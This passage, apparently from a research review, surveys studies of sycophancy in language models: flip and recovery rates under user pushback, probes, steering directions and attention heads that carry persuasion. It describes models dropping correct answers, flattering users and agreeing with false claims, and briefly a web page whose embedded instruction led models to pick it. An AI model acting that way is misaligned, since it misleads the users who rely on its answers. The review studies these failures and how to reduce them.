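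*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that ordinary probes can detect well but steer poorly because they rely partly on dimensions with little influence on the output. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

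### How pushback affected the models' answers

The behavioural results don't depend on any direction. The odds ratio in the table is the number of questions where only the emotional objection caused a flip, divided by the number where only plain doubt did.

| Model | Flips | Recoveries | Flips ÷ recoveries | Odds ratio, emotional to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 | 1.00 |
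| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 | 1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 | 2.37 |

Plain doubt swayed Qwen2.5-7B more than emotional appeals did, and the reverse was true for Llama-3.1-8B. Both differences are statistically significant. A single setting for persuadability could raise or lower a model's response to every objection, but it could not by itself change which type works better. At a minimum, the two model families must also differ in how strongly each type of objection registers.

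The ratio of flips (correct answers abandoned) to recoveries (wrong answers corrected) fell steadily with model size in both families, although Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that flips would outnumber recoveries at every size. Most of the change came from recoveries, which rose from 3.6% to 22.9% between the smallest and largest Qwen models, while flips fell only from 17.9% to 15.1%. The larger models were not much harder to sway than the smallest ones, but they were far more likely to reach the right answer when they reconsidered a wrong one. The ratio changed smoothly, whereas the AUROC in Qwen jumped, so the appearance of a readable direction doesn't explain the change in behaviour.

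A ratio of 1 does not make pushback harmless. If a is the share of answers that are correct at first, c the recovery rate and k the flip rate, Lee gives the change in accuracy as:

Δ = (1 − a)·c − a·k

Pushback therefore helps only if *a* is below c/(c + k). With the rates in the table, that limit is 60% for Qwen2.5-14B and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions that a model mostly gets right, the same pushback would lower its accuracy.

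### Measurement choices that changed the conclusions

The wording of the objections mattered a great deal. In the first study, the odds that Llama-3.2-1B would abandon its answer were four times as high after the emotional sentence as after plain doubt. This difference disappeared when each type of objection was tested with five wordings. Some of the new wordings left out the request to reconsider, and models then tended to dispute the premise. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. Such replies made up between 50% and 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

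Grading caused further errors. A program that searches a reply for the correct answer will mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the answer is Mars. In the first study, this method underestimated capitulation by 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. Counting abandonments as flips can also reverse a comparison. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the odds ratio of emotional to plain objections was 0.41 for flips alone but 1.47 with abandonments included. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded more accurately than a text search, but its grades matched one researcher's on only 81% of 200 replies.

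Technical settings had effects as large as some of the findings. Running a model at 16-bit instead of 32-bit numerical precision changed the verdict in about one trial in ten. The software used for the ablations also made Llama-3.1-8B fall into repetitive loops in 13% of trials, compared with less than 1% with the ordinary software. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they don't bias the comparison, but the causal test still ran on a model that was behaving abnormally.

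The limit on reply length is another such choice. Lee gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions and objected to its answers. When the model could write at most 96 tokens before answering again, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its correct ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Aamir and Bin Adil capped replies at 150 tokens and told their models to be concise, so they may have underestimated recoveries. However, extra reasoning probably helps less with trivia than with problems a model can work through.

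### The case for attention heads

Months earlier, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, had reported strong signals of capitulation in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have only 3 to 4 billion parameters. They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then expressed doubt about the answers. They trained linear probes to distinguish cases where the model changed its answer from cases where it kept it. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLPs, the components that transform each position separately. Among attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

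They then steered each type of component away from the direction its probes associated with flipping. The table shows the share of correct answers that flipped.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
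| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Llama, steering the heads halved the flip rate and worked much better than steering in a random direction. The Gemma result is weak. If the test set had 164 questions, as the published percentages suggest, Gemma's flips fell only from 35 out of 86 correct answers to 31 out of 90. The effect carried over unevenly to other question sets, with Gemma's flip rate falling from 52.0% to 44.4% on one and from 52.4% to 51.5% on another.

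The disagreement is sharp for Llama-3.2-3B, which the second study by Aamir and Bin Adil also tested. Their best attention head in that model had an AUROC of 0.650, slightly below the 0.655 they required to rule out a lucky result among 672 heads. They did find heads above the corresponding level in the three largest models, but those models formally failed because of a separate, badly suited threshold.

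The most important difference is probably whether the probes had access to the model's second answer. Aamir and Bin Adil probed the model before it began that answer. Genadi and colleagues don't state where in the text they probed, but their labelled examples include the second answer, and they describe the relevant heads as attending to the user's doubt and the model's own apology. A probe with access to "My apologies" is detecting a capitulation that has already begun. That would explain an accuracy of 99.6%, but it would also make the probe much less useful for finding out why the model gives in.

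Genadi and colleagues also compared questions where the model gave in with different questions where it kept its answer, so their probes could have been detecting differences in topic or difficulty. Aamir and Bin Adil ruled this out by comparing trials of the same question.

These differences cast doubt on the probe accuracy, but they don't explain the steering result in Llama. Ablation tests whether a model normally relies on a direction, whereas steering adds a push that may change behaviour through a component with no part in ordinary capitulation, so steering the heads could work even if they carried little information about an upcoming flip. Steering in the residual stream may have worked poorly because Genadi and colleagues used trained probes, rather than because of the location. Sadeghi and Becker's findings suggest that a difference in means might have worked better there.

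In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël instead locates the mechanism in the model's weights. Noël reports that, in ten of eleven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the dominant part of a single MLP weight matrix mediates sycophancy, and that compressing it reduces sycophancy by 31 to 77 points. Noël studies models that disavow a fact when a user states the opposite belief, and edits weights rather than activations. This result doesn't directly contradict the finding that small models lack a usable direction, because a model can apply the same weight matrix to every prompt without its activations showing in advance which answers will flip.

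### Less responsive, or more attached to the first answer?

A direction that reduces flips might favour correct answers, favour the model's first answer, or make the model less responsive to objections. Measuring recoveries helps to distinguish these possibilities, because a direction that favours correct answers should not reduce recoveries. Aamir and Bin Adil report how ablation affects flips but do not report its effect on recoveries, so their result is compatible with all three.

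Lee measured both in Qwen3-4B. The direction was the average activation for correct answers that the model kept, minus the average for those it gave up, taken just after the objection. Adding it at one layer cut flips from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut recoveries from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. The steering made the model stick to its answers whether or not they were right. Random directions of the same size had no consistent effect. In Qwen3-8B the direction had only a weak effect, and in OLMo-2 7B it did no better than a random one.

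This still doesn't show that the direction changed the slope. A fixed bonus for the model's first answer would also reduce both flips and recoveries, and Lee can't distinguish the two explanations because he tested only one objection at one strength. Until someone tests objections of several strengths, a fixed bonus is the more likely explanation, because Bigelow and colleagues found an additive pattern for persona directions.

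Lee's evidence for the direction is also limited to short replies, because Lee tested it on Qwen3-4B without letting the model reason before its second answer. In a separate test, Lee trained a probe to tell which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which correct answers the model would abandon. The probe's AUROC reached 0.67 in Qwen3-4B with 96-token replies, but it did no better than chance with 1,024-token replies. Lee took the activations after the objection and before the replies diverged, so the difference must come from what the model wrote next. At that point, the model may already have a general readiness to change its answer that decides the outcome only when its reply is short.

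The attention-head steering by Genadi and colleagues looks more selective. Their published accuracies and flip rates imply that recoveries rose from 24% to 39% in Gemma and fell from 25% to about 22% in Llama. In Llama, the intervention halved the flips but barely changed recoveries, unlike the intervention in Qwen3-4B. Each recovery rate is based on about 80 wrong answers, and nobody has repeated the test with several strengths of objection. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that reducing attention to a user's suggestion removed both the harm of wrong suggestions and the benefit of correct ones, so intervening on attention is not always selective.

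Steering along a direction can also change more than responses to pushback. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement. This made the model much less likely to endorse whatever opinion the user stated, but it also cut the model's agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%. A test with only false or debatable claims would not have detected this drop.

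For persuadability, the corresponding harm would be a weaker response to good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* compares a direction for yielding to pressure with one for updating on evidence, and finds average cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across four models and four sets of questions. Part of this similarity is probably built in, because the paper computes both directions by subtracting the activations for a prompt with no second message, so both include whatever any second message adds. When the overlap between the two directions was removed before steering, 10 of 36 settings improved updating on evidence without increasing flips, up from 5. The best of the nine settings for Llama-3.1-8B, which acted on attention heads, reduced flips by 9.4 points and raised corrections after a reference note by 4.5 points. Some of this gain may be luck, because the setting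 was the best of nine and the test set had only 120 questions.

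## Is sycophancy one disposition or several?

The experiments in the previous section looked for a direction behind one behaviour, giving up an answer after a user objects. If a model has a general disposition to yield, related internal states should also appear when it endorses a user's opinion or repeats a user's false claim. Researchers have checked this by measuring the angles between directions for different behaviours and testing whether a direction built from one behaviour transfers to the others.

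### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviours that a single sycophancy score would mix together. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer, two of them are:

sycophantic agreement: y = c, and c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c, and c = y*

The third, sycophantic praise, is exaggerated flattery of the user, regardless of the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. The questions covered simple arithmetic, such as 18 − 12, and simple facts about topics such as cities and translations. The user was a professor, so calling them brilliant over a simple subtraction was clearly excessive. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim, to avoid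 mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

The difference-in-means direction for each behaviour is the mean activation at the end of replies that showed it, minus the mean at the end of all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine 0.99). By layer 25 they were almost unrelated (0.07), and from layer 30 their similarity partly recovered. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

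Steering along each direction seemed to change the corresponding behaviour and have little effect on the other two. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour across layers, followed by the largest change in either of the others, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
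| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction that made the model more agreeable would also have raised only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum. Reversing that direction would have lowered only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

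Steering had more room to change the model's answers on a harder test based on common misconceptions. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement cut agreement with misinformation to 45.3% and barely changed agreement with true claims (6.0%). Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and agreement with misinformation to 50.7%. The two directions therefore have different effects, but steering against sycophantic agreement removed less than a tenth of it.

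### Is the difference just truth?

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the answer is correct, so the directions might separate without any mechanism specific to yielding. Suppose that the activations contain a component of size *a* when the model agrees and, at right angles to it, a component of size *t* when its answer is correct. If all four combinations of agreement and correctness are equally common, the procedure gives directions proportional to:

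sycophantic agreement: (a, −t)

genuine agreement: (a, t)

cosine = (a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

Before the model represents correctness, *t* is zero and the cosine is 1, but the cosine falls to 0.07 when *t* reaches 93% of *a*. The observed divergence could therefore occur even if a general agreement component stayed at full strength in every layer.

This account also predicts that steering along the sycophantic direction will affect the model more when the user is wrong than when the user is right. The direction adds agreement and subtracts correctness. Both changes push the model towards a wrong claim, but they work against each other when the claim is right.

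*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the data from Vennemeyer and colleagues to train a sycophancy detector. Genuine agreements make up 29% of the negative examples, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them. However, every sycophantic reply in the training data is false and every candid reply is true, so a probe that had learned only to detect falsehood would still succeed. Adding replies that wrongly contradict a correct user would expose such a probe, because it would label them sycophantic.

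Some evidence suggests that yielding involves more than ordinary falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between these areas but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers that Llama-3.3-70B had changed to match a user's. Genadi and colleagues similarly found that steering Gemma-3-4B along a truthfulness direction improved its accuracy but did little to stop users from changing its answers.

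These results may not apply to the directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. Their unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims, so it probably read the sycophantic replies used to find the directions rather than generating them. For the model, reading a false reply may be more like reading any other false statement than like giving in.

### Why genuine agreement matters for good updating

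A model can use the same words, such as "Yes, it's 6", to accept a valid correction or give in to a mistaken one. Separate controls for the two behaviors could stop it from giving in to mistaken corrections while still letting it accept valid ones.

But Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly tested genuine agreement on questions that the model could already answer, so when the user gave the right answer, the model had nothing to correct. An intervention that preserved this kind of agreement might still stop the model from learning that it was wrong.

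Truth is also an imperfect standard for judging an update. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available at the time. A model that adopts a misprint from a normally reliable reference book may have updated reasonably, while one that adopts a user's lucky guess has not. Labels based only on whether the final answer is true would misclassify both cases.

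### Factual claims and opinions

A model can praise a user without changing its answer, so the independence of praise from agreement is weak evidence about persuadability. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) makes a more relevant comparison, between giving in on facts and giving in on opinions.

In the factual conversations, the user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it. In the opinion conversations, the user stated a strong view and the assistant disagreed from a more neutral position. In both, the user then objected with one of ten phrases, such as "No, that's not true", and the model under study replied. GPT-5 judged whether that reply accepted the claim or endorsed the opinion. For each model and subject type, Baez and colleagues assembled 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations, then built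 probes and difference-in-means steering vectors from activations at the end of the last reply.

The factual and opinion steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. The transfer results differed in the same way. The steering columns show the largest change in the rate of sycophantic replies, in percentage points.

| Built from → tested on | Gemma, probe AUROC | Gemma, steering | Llama, probe AUROC | Llama, steering |
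|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual → factual | 0.98 | 68 | 0.91 | 22 |
| Opinion → factual | 0.87 | 64 | 0.70 | 11 |
| Opinion → opinion | 0.93 | 80 | 0.92 | 59 |
| Factual → opinion | 0.91 | 82 | 0.61 | 19 |

In Gemma, a vector built from one subtype steered the other about as well as that subtype's own vector did. In Llama, using the other subtype's vector halved the effect on factual replies and cut the effect on opinions by about two thirds. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two subtypes in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately.

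Gemma's shared direction may partly reflect similar wording when it concedes. A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies had an AUROC of 0.97 on factual conversations and 0.91 on opinions, almost matching the probes. One of its sycophantic replies began "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies." The probes read activations after such phrases, so they could succeed by recognising an apology. For Llama, the words alone gave 0.88 and 0.84, so the probes captured somewhat more beyond the wording.

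The steering results show that Gemma's direction affects what the model writes, but not whether it changes how readily the model updates. GPT-5 graded the replies by whether they explicitly validated the user. A direction that made Gemma more apologetic could raise that score without changing its answer to the original question. Similarly, OLMo-2 often conceded in Lee's tests but kept its answer.

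### How principal angles reveal partial overlap

A cosine compares two directions, but a behaviour may involve a set of directions, called a subspace. Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen. For example, two walls that meet at the corner of a room share the vertical direction, so their first principal angle is 0°. Their horizontal directions are at right angles, so the second is 90°.

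Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used this method on three proposed modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. System prompts told the model to respond as someone who valued warmth and harmony, someone who sought approval through charm, someone who feared conflict, or a balanced and honest person. For each situation, they computed:

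shift = (activation under a sycophantic persona) − (activation under the balanced persona)

They then took the 50 dimensions that captured most of the variation in each persona's shifts and compared these subspaces at layer 18. The table shows how many dimensions had a cosine above 0.9, an angle below about 26°.

| Pair of personas | Closely shared dimensions, out of 50 | Cosine between average shifts |
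|---|---|---|
| Harmony-seeking and conflict-avoiding | 17 | 0.87 |
| Harmony-seeking and approval-seeking | 13 | 0.75 |
| Approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding | 8 | 0.63 |

Random 50-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activations would typically have no cosine above about 0.23, so this overlap is far beyond chance. The most closely aligned dimensions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the shifts. Jain and colleagues interpret these dimensions as a common sycophancy axis, and the modes as differing only in dimensions that each account for less variation. If so, a single steering vector could make the model more sycophantic without selecting a particular mode.

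Part of this shared structure comes from the study's design. Jain and colleagues built all three personas around flexibility, or willingness to accommodate others, and subtracted the same balanced-persona activation from each sycophantic one. This subtraction alone would have given the average shifts cosines of 0.5 with one another if all four personas had moved the activations equal distances in unrelated directions. The observed cosines are higher than 0.5, but they are weaker evidence of shared structure than a comparison with zero would suggest.

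Differences between the inputs may also explain the separation between the modes more simply than three mechanisms for yielding would. Linear probes identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but they read the activations after the model had processed four different system prompts. Jain and colleagues checked this by writing 80 scenarios without personas, and new probes still told the three modes apart with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each mode had its own kind of trigger, such as a vulnerable person seeking reassurance or an angry person threatening retaliation, so the probes may have detected the situation rather than the model's reason for agreeing.

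Probes trained on the personas were at first only 35% accurate on these scenarios at layer 18, where chance was 33%. After Jain and colleagues corrected for the overall effect of adding a persona, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. The personas and the scenarios therefore seem to produce overlapping but different states. None of these tests measured whether the model changed an earlier answer, so they offer only indirect evidence about persuadability.

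Buchan also found partial overlap between sycophantic and factual agreement in Llama-3-8B. The first principal angle between the two subspaces was 24°, but most of the others were between 65° and 89°. Some of that separation may reflect subject matter, because the sycophantic examples were mostly about preferences, such as cats or dogs, while the factual ones were about matters such as the shape of the Earth. Buchan's steering direction still lay almost equally in both subspaces, which helps explain why it reduced both kinds of agreement.

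### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

Ying and colleagues' results on truthfulness show how general and specific directions can coexist. Their probes transferred poorly between plain statements and sycophantic answers, but a single probe trained on all the types together worked well on each. A probe trained on one type may combine a general signal with features specific to that type, and those features can make the probe less accurate on other types.

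Llama shows the same pattern for factual and opinion sycophancy. Probes transferred weakly between the two, but one trained on a mixture of both had an AUROC of 0.92 on each. One direction can therefore detect both subtypes. This doesn't prove that the model has a general yielding signal or uses that direction to control both behaviors, because a probe could also detect both by adding together two entirely separate directions.

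Specific directions often steer models better than general ones. Ying and colleagues found that steering along a specific truth direction increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the most general one slightly reduced it. Baez and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy in Llama to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% with a combined vector, and to 9% and 7% by adjusting the two vectors separately. A persona vector that treats sycophancy as one character trait can likewise have a broad effect while mixing several behaviours.

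Ordinary cosines are also a rough guide to transfer. They count every dimension equally, including the many along which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √[(uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv)]

Here u and v are the two probe directions. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well their probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The contrast between 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama is therefore less informative than the transfer tests, which agree with it.

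Whether a model treats facts and opinions alike seems to depend on the model, but we can't tell why from only two. Gemma and Llama were trained differently, and Baez and colleagues steered them at different depths. Gemma was also sycophantic in 74% of the factual conversations, compared with 34% for Llama.

### Yielding to users and accepting good evidence

The distinction that matters most for persuadability may not be between kinds of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested whether giving in to a user's factual claims shares a mechanism with accepting information from an expert, a textbook or a search tool. In their behavioural tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5's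 resistance also meant that it missed corrections.

Differences in initial confidence could explain that contrast between models. But prompts that discouraged a model from deferring to the user also made the same model less responsive to credible sources. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer had little effect on how far they followed the user's false claims, which is hard to explain if they were only seeking approval.

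Shapira and colleagues then looked for weights that contribute to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much removing each weight would suppress sycophantic answers, excluded weights that mattered for neutral questions and general instructions, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million. The models became less likely to give in to users, including on new questions and with new wordings, and their general abilities stayed close to normal. They also became less responsive to credible sources, even when those sources would have corrected a mistake.

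Removing the weights also reduced how far the log-odds moved from each model's starting answer. Greater initial confidence alone would not produce that result, so the reduction is better evidence of a change in slope than a lower flip rate would be. But it doesn't show that the model has a setting it uses to scale its responsiveness, because removing the weights may only have blocked part of the route by which claims affect the answer.

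When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Selections from different samples of sycophantic examples overlapped by 70% to 85%, so giving in on facts and updating on credible sources share some weights but not all. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or on excessive validation of users' moral views. Giving in on facts therefore seems to have more in common with ordinary updating than with flattery.

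Even on factual questions, a model may give in through more than one mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that giving in after a user named a wrong answer relied on largely different attention heads from giving in after a user only asked "Are you sure?"

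## What happens inside a model when a hint or an argument changes its answer?

Similar directions or shared weights suggest that two kinds of yielding are related, but they don't show how a user's words affect the model's answer. Attention heads are the natural place to look, because only they move information between tokens in a transformer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to trace the whole path from the words of a persuasive passage to the letter the model picks.

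The study used 489 factual questions with four options each. For each question, nine passages argued for the same wrong option. Three appealed to logic, three to credibility and three to emotion. The passage came before the list of options. In the control version, the user said instead that they had no preferred answer. A system message in both versions told the model to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user. Even so, the passages turned between 34% and 63% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones.

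### The route from the passage to the answer

According to Sun and colleagues, heads in the early and middle layers first move information from the passage to the tokens of the options. This changes the routing feature, a single number that each option's tokens carry. A few later heads, which they call decision heads, then attend most to the option with the highest value and copy it to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

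The researchers worked backwards from the answer. To find the decision heads, they took cases where a passage had changed the answer and replaced the output of one component c with its output on the control prompt. The restoration score is the average gain in the probability of the correct answer:

R(c) = average of [p(correct | passage, c restored) − p(correct | passage)]

In Llama-3 8B, one of the 1,024 attention heads scored 47 percentage points, and the next highest scored 12. Gemma-3 12B and OLMo-2 7B also had one dominant head each. Qwen3 4B had two dominant heads, and restoring both together raised the probability by 80 points.

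Sun and colleagues then found that three directions accounted for 85% of the variation in the output of Llama's decision head. In the space defined by those directions, the outputs formed four clusters, one per option, near the corners of a tetrahedron (a triangular pyramid). Three is the fewest dimensions in which four points can all be equally far apart. When a passage changed the model's answer, the output moved from the correct option's corner to the target's corner; otherwise it stayed where it was. Restoring only the part of the output inside this space recovered 50 points of probability, while restoring everything outside it recovered nothing.

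Sun and colleagues describe this as a sharp jump rather than a gradual loss of confidence. The jump is less surprising for two reasons. They kept only cases in which the winning option led by at least 10 percentage points, both with and without the passage, which removed most of the near-ties that might have fallen between corners. Attention also depends exponentially on its scores, so a smooth change in those scores can shift nearly all of a head's attention from one option to another. The decision head could therefore jump even if a passage builds up support for its target gradually.

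The decision heads seem to copy an option rather than compute which one is right. The options' tokens already encode which option they belong to, and the heads pass this information on almost unchanged. When Sun and colleagues restored only where Llama's decision head attended, and left the copied information alone, they recovered 42 of the 47 points.

Where a head attends depends on a query, computed at the current token, and a key, computed at each earlier token. Sun and colleagues approximated the decision head's attention score for option j as a product of three numbers:

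score(j) ≈ c · q · k_j

Here c is a positive constant, q comes from the last token of the prompt, and k_j is the routing feature of option j. Since c and q are the same for every option, the option with the largest k_j gets the most attention. To test this, they removed the feature from all the keys and added it back to one option at eight times its usual standard deviation. They did this for each option in turn, so if the change had no effect, the model would pick the altered option 25% of the time.

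| Model | Correct answers lost to passages | Gain from restoring the decision head | Gain from restoring its attention only | Selection of the option with the raised feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47% | 47 points | 42 points | 56% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 34% | 66 points | 57 points | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 63% | 36 points | 27 points | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B (two heads) | 54% | 36 and 28 points | 28 and 20 points | 90% |

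Random directions left the selection rate at about 25%. The routing feature clearly has a causal effect, but even at eight standard deviations, an extreme setting, Llama chose another option 44% of the time. One number per option is a useful but incomplete summary of the routing.

Finally, to find what changes the feature, Sun and colleagues replaced the target's name in each passage with a phrase such as "a person" and kept the versions that the model answered correctly. They swapped the outputs of eight earlier heads, at the option tokens, between the original and anonymised versions. In Llama, giving the anonymised prompt the original outputs reproduced 72% of the difference that the name made. The figure was 66% in OLMo, 32% in Qwen and 12% in Gemma, although the reverse swap undid 63% of the difference in Gemma. In related swaps of whole layers, holding the decision heads' attention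 fixed removed much of the effect, so much of the influence runs through that attention.

### Argument, name or evidence?

These earlier heads attended disproportionately to names, which made up less than 6% of a passage's tokens but drew 29% of the attention the heads directed from the target option's text to the passage. A passage may therefore change the model's answer mainly by mentioning an option, whatever it says in the option's favour.

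Sun and colleagues partly tested this by replacing names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. Llama then lost 34% of its correct answers instead of 47%, and Qwen lost 27% instead of 54%, with similar falls in the other two models. The same decision heads still had the highest restoration scores. A passage can therefore change answers without the literal name, but it changes considerably fewer when it points to the option less directly. The study didn't vary the quality of the reasoning while keeping the mention of the option constant, so it doesn't show how much the argument itself contributes.

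The decision heads also respond to good evidence. In another test, a short story didn't give enough information to answer a question, so the right answer was that it could not be determined. A longer version added facts that settled the question. Copying one head's output from the longer version into the shorter one produced the supported answer in 45% of cases in Llama and 47% in Gemma. In both models, this head was also the one with the most influence under persuasion. OLMo's decision head had the second-largest effect among its heads, at 40%. Qwen's two decision heads ranked first and third but changed only 6% and 1% of answers.

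The decision heads therefore have a general role in selecting an option, and persuasion acts through them. Disabling them would also interfere with legitimate updates to the model's answer. A more selective defence would have to change what leads the heads to select one option over another.

### An edit that makes the model harder or easier to sway

Sun and colleagues tried such a defence by adding a small correction to the decision heads' keys. The correction extracts two numbers from each token and uses them to adjust how much attention the token receives. They trained it to favour the correct option over the one the passage supported, while preserving the model's answers to ordinary prompts. The table shows accuracy on new questions after persuasion.

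| Model | No edit | Edit | Edit with its sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 54% | 75% | 22% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 68% | 80% | 37% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 49% | 90% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 75% | 15% |

Without a passage, the edited models kept 95% to 96% of their original answers. Editing randomly chosen heads in the same way had almost no effect. An edit trained on only two kinds of appeal also raised accuracy on the third kind, by 8.5 to 45 points. Judging by the published percentages, the test sets had only 28 to 47 questions per model, so the exact gains are uncertain.

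The edit was less selective in a second task, where the model had to choose the best of four web pages and one page contained an instruction to choose it. With the edit, Llama chose that page 37% of the time, down from 84%, and OLMo chose it 2% of the time, down from 47%. But the edit also changed between 18% and 32% of the models' choices when no page contained such an instruction.

Every passage in the question-answering test argued for a wrong option, so the edit may make the model discount whichever option a passage supports. In that case, it would also stop the model from accepting a correction. Or the edit may strengthen the option the model would have chosen anyway, which would change the intercept rather than the slope. Testing passages that argue for the correct answer, at several strengths, would help distinguish these possibilities.

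### How a stated opinion differs from bare doubt

A user can also sway a model without giving an argument. Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B science questions and added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They studied questions that each model answered correctly without this sentence and incorrectly with it.

To separate the opinion's effect from ordinary answering, they made a third version of each question that stated no opinion and swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model's answer then changes from D to B because B is now correct. A head that matters in both comparisons helps to retrieve answers in general, while one that matters only when the user has stated an opinion probably carries that opinion.

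In Llama, the opinion heads sit in earlier layers than the answer-retrieval heads. The opinion starts to affect the last token's residual stream around layer 12, while the answer appears there only from layer 17. Restoring the outputs of four early opinion heads cut the share of answers that followed the user from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is spread more widely in Mistral and Gemma, where restoring ten heads in each model still left 19% and 23% of answers following the user. The answer-retrieval heads resemble the decision heads that Sun and colleagues describe, since they carry whichever answer the model ends up giving.

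The opinion heads seem to pass on a pointer to the user's choice rather than the choice itself. Chen and colleagues copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. The first question's wrong answer became considerably more likely when the output came from an answer-retrieval head, but the effect was about a fifth as large when it came from an opinion head. This is what one would expect if the opinion head's output meant something like "the option the user named", which depends on the original prompt for its meaning.

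They then repeated the search for early heads in Llama with other kinds of prompts. The first three rows of the table compare these results with those from the original format. The last row compares bare doubt with the second row's format, in which the user names a wrong option after the model's first answer.

| How the user expresses the view | Correlation of heads' effects between the two formats | Shared heads among the top ten |
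|---|---|---|
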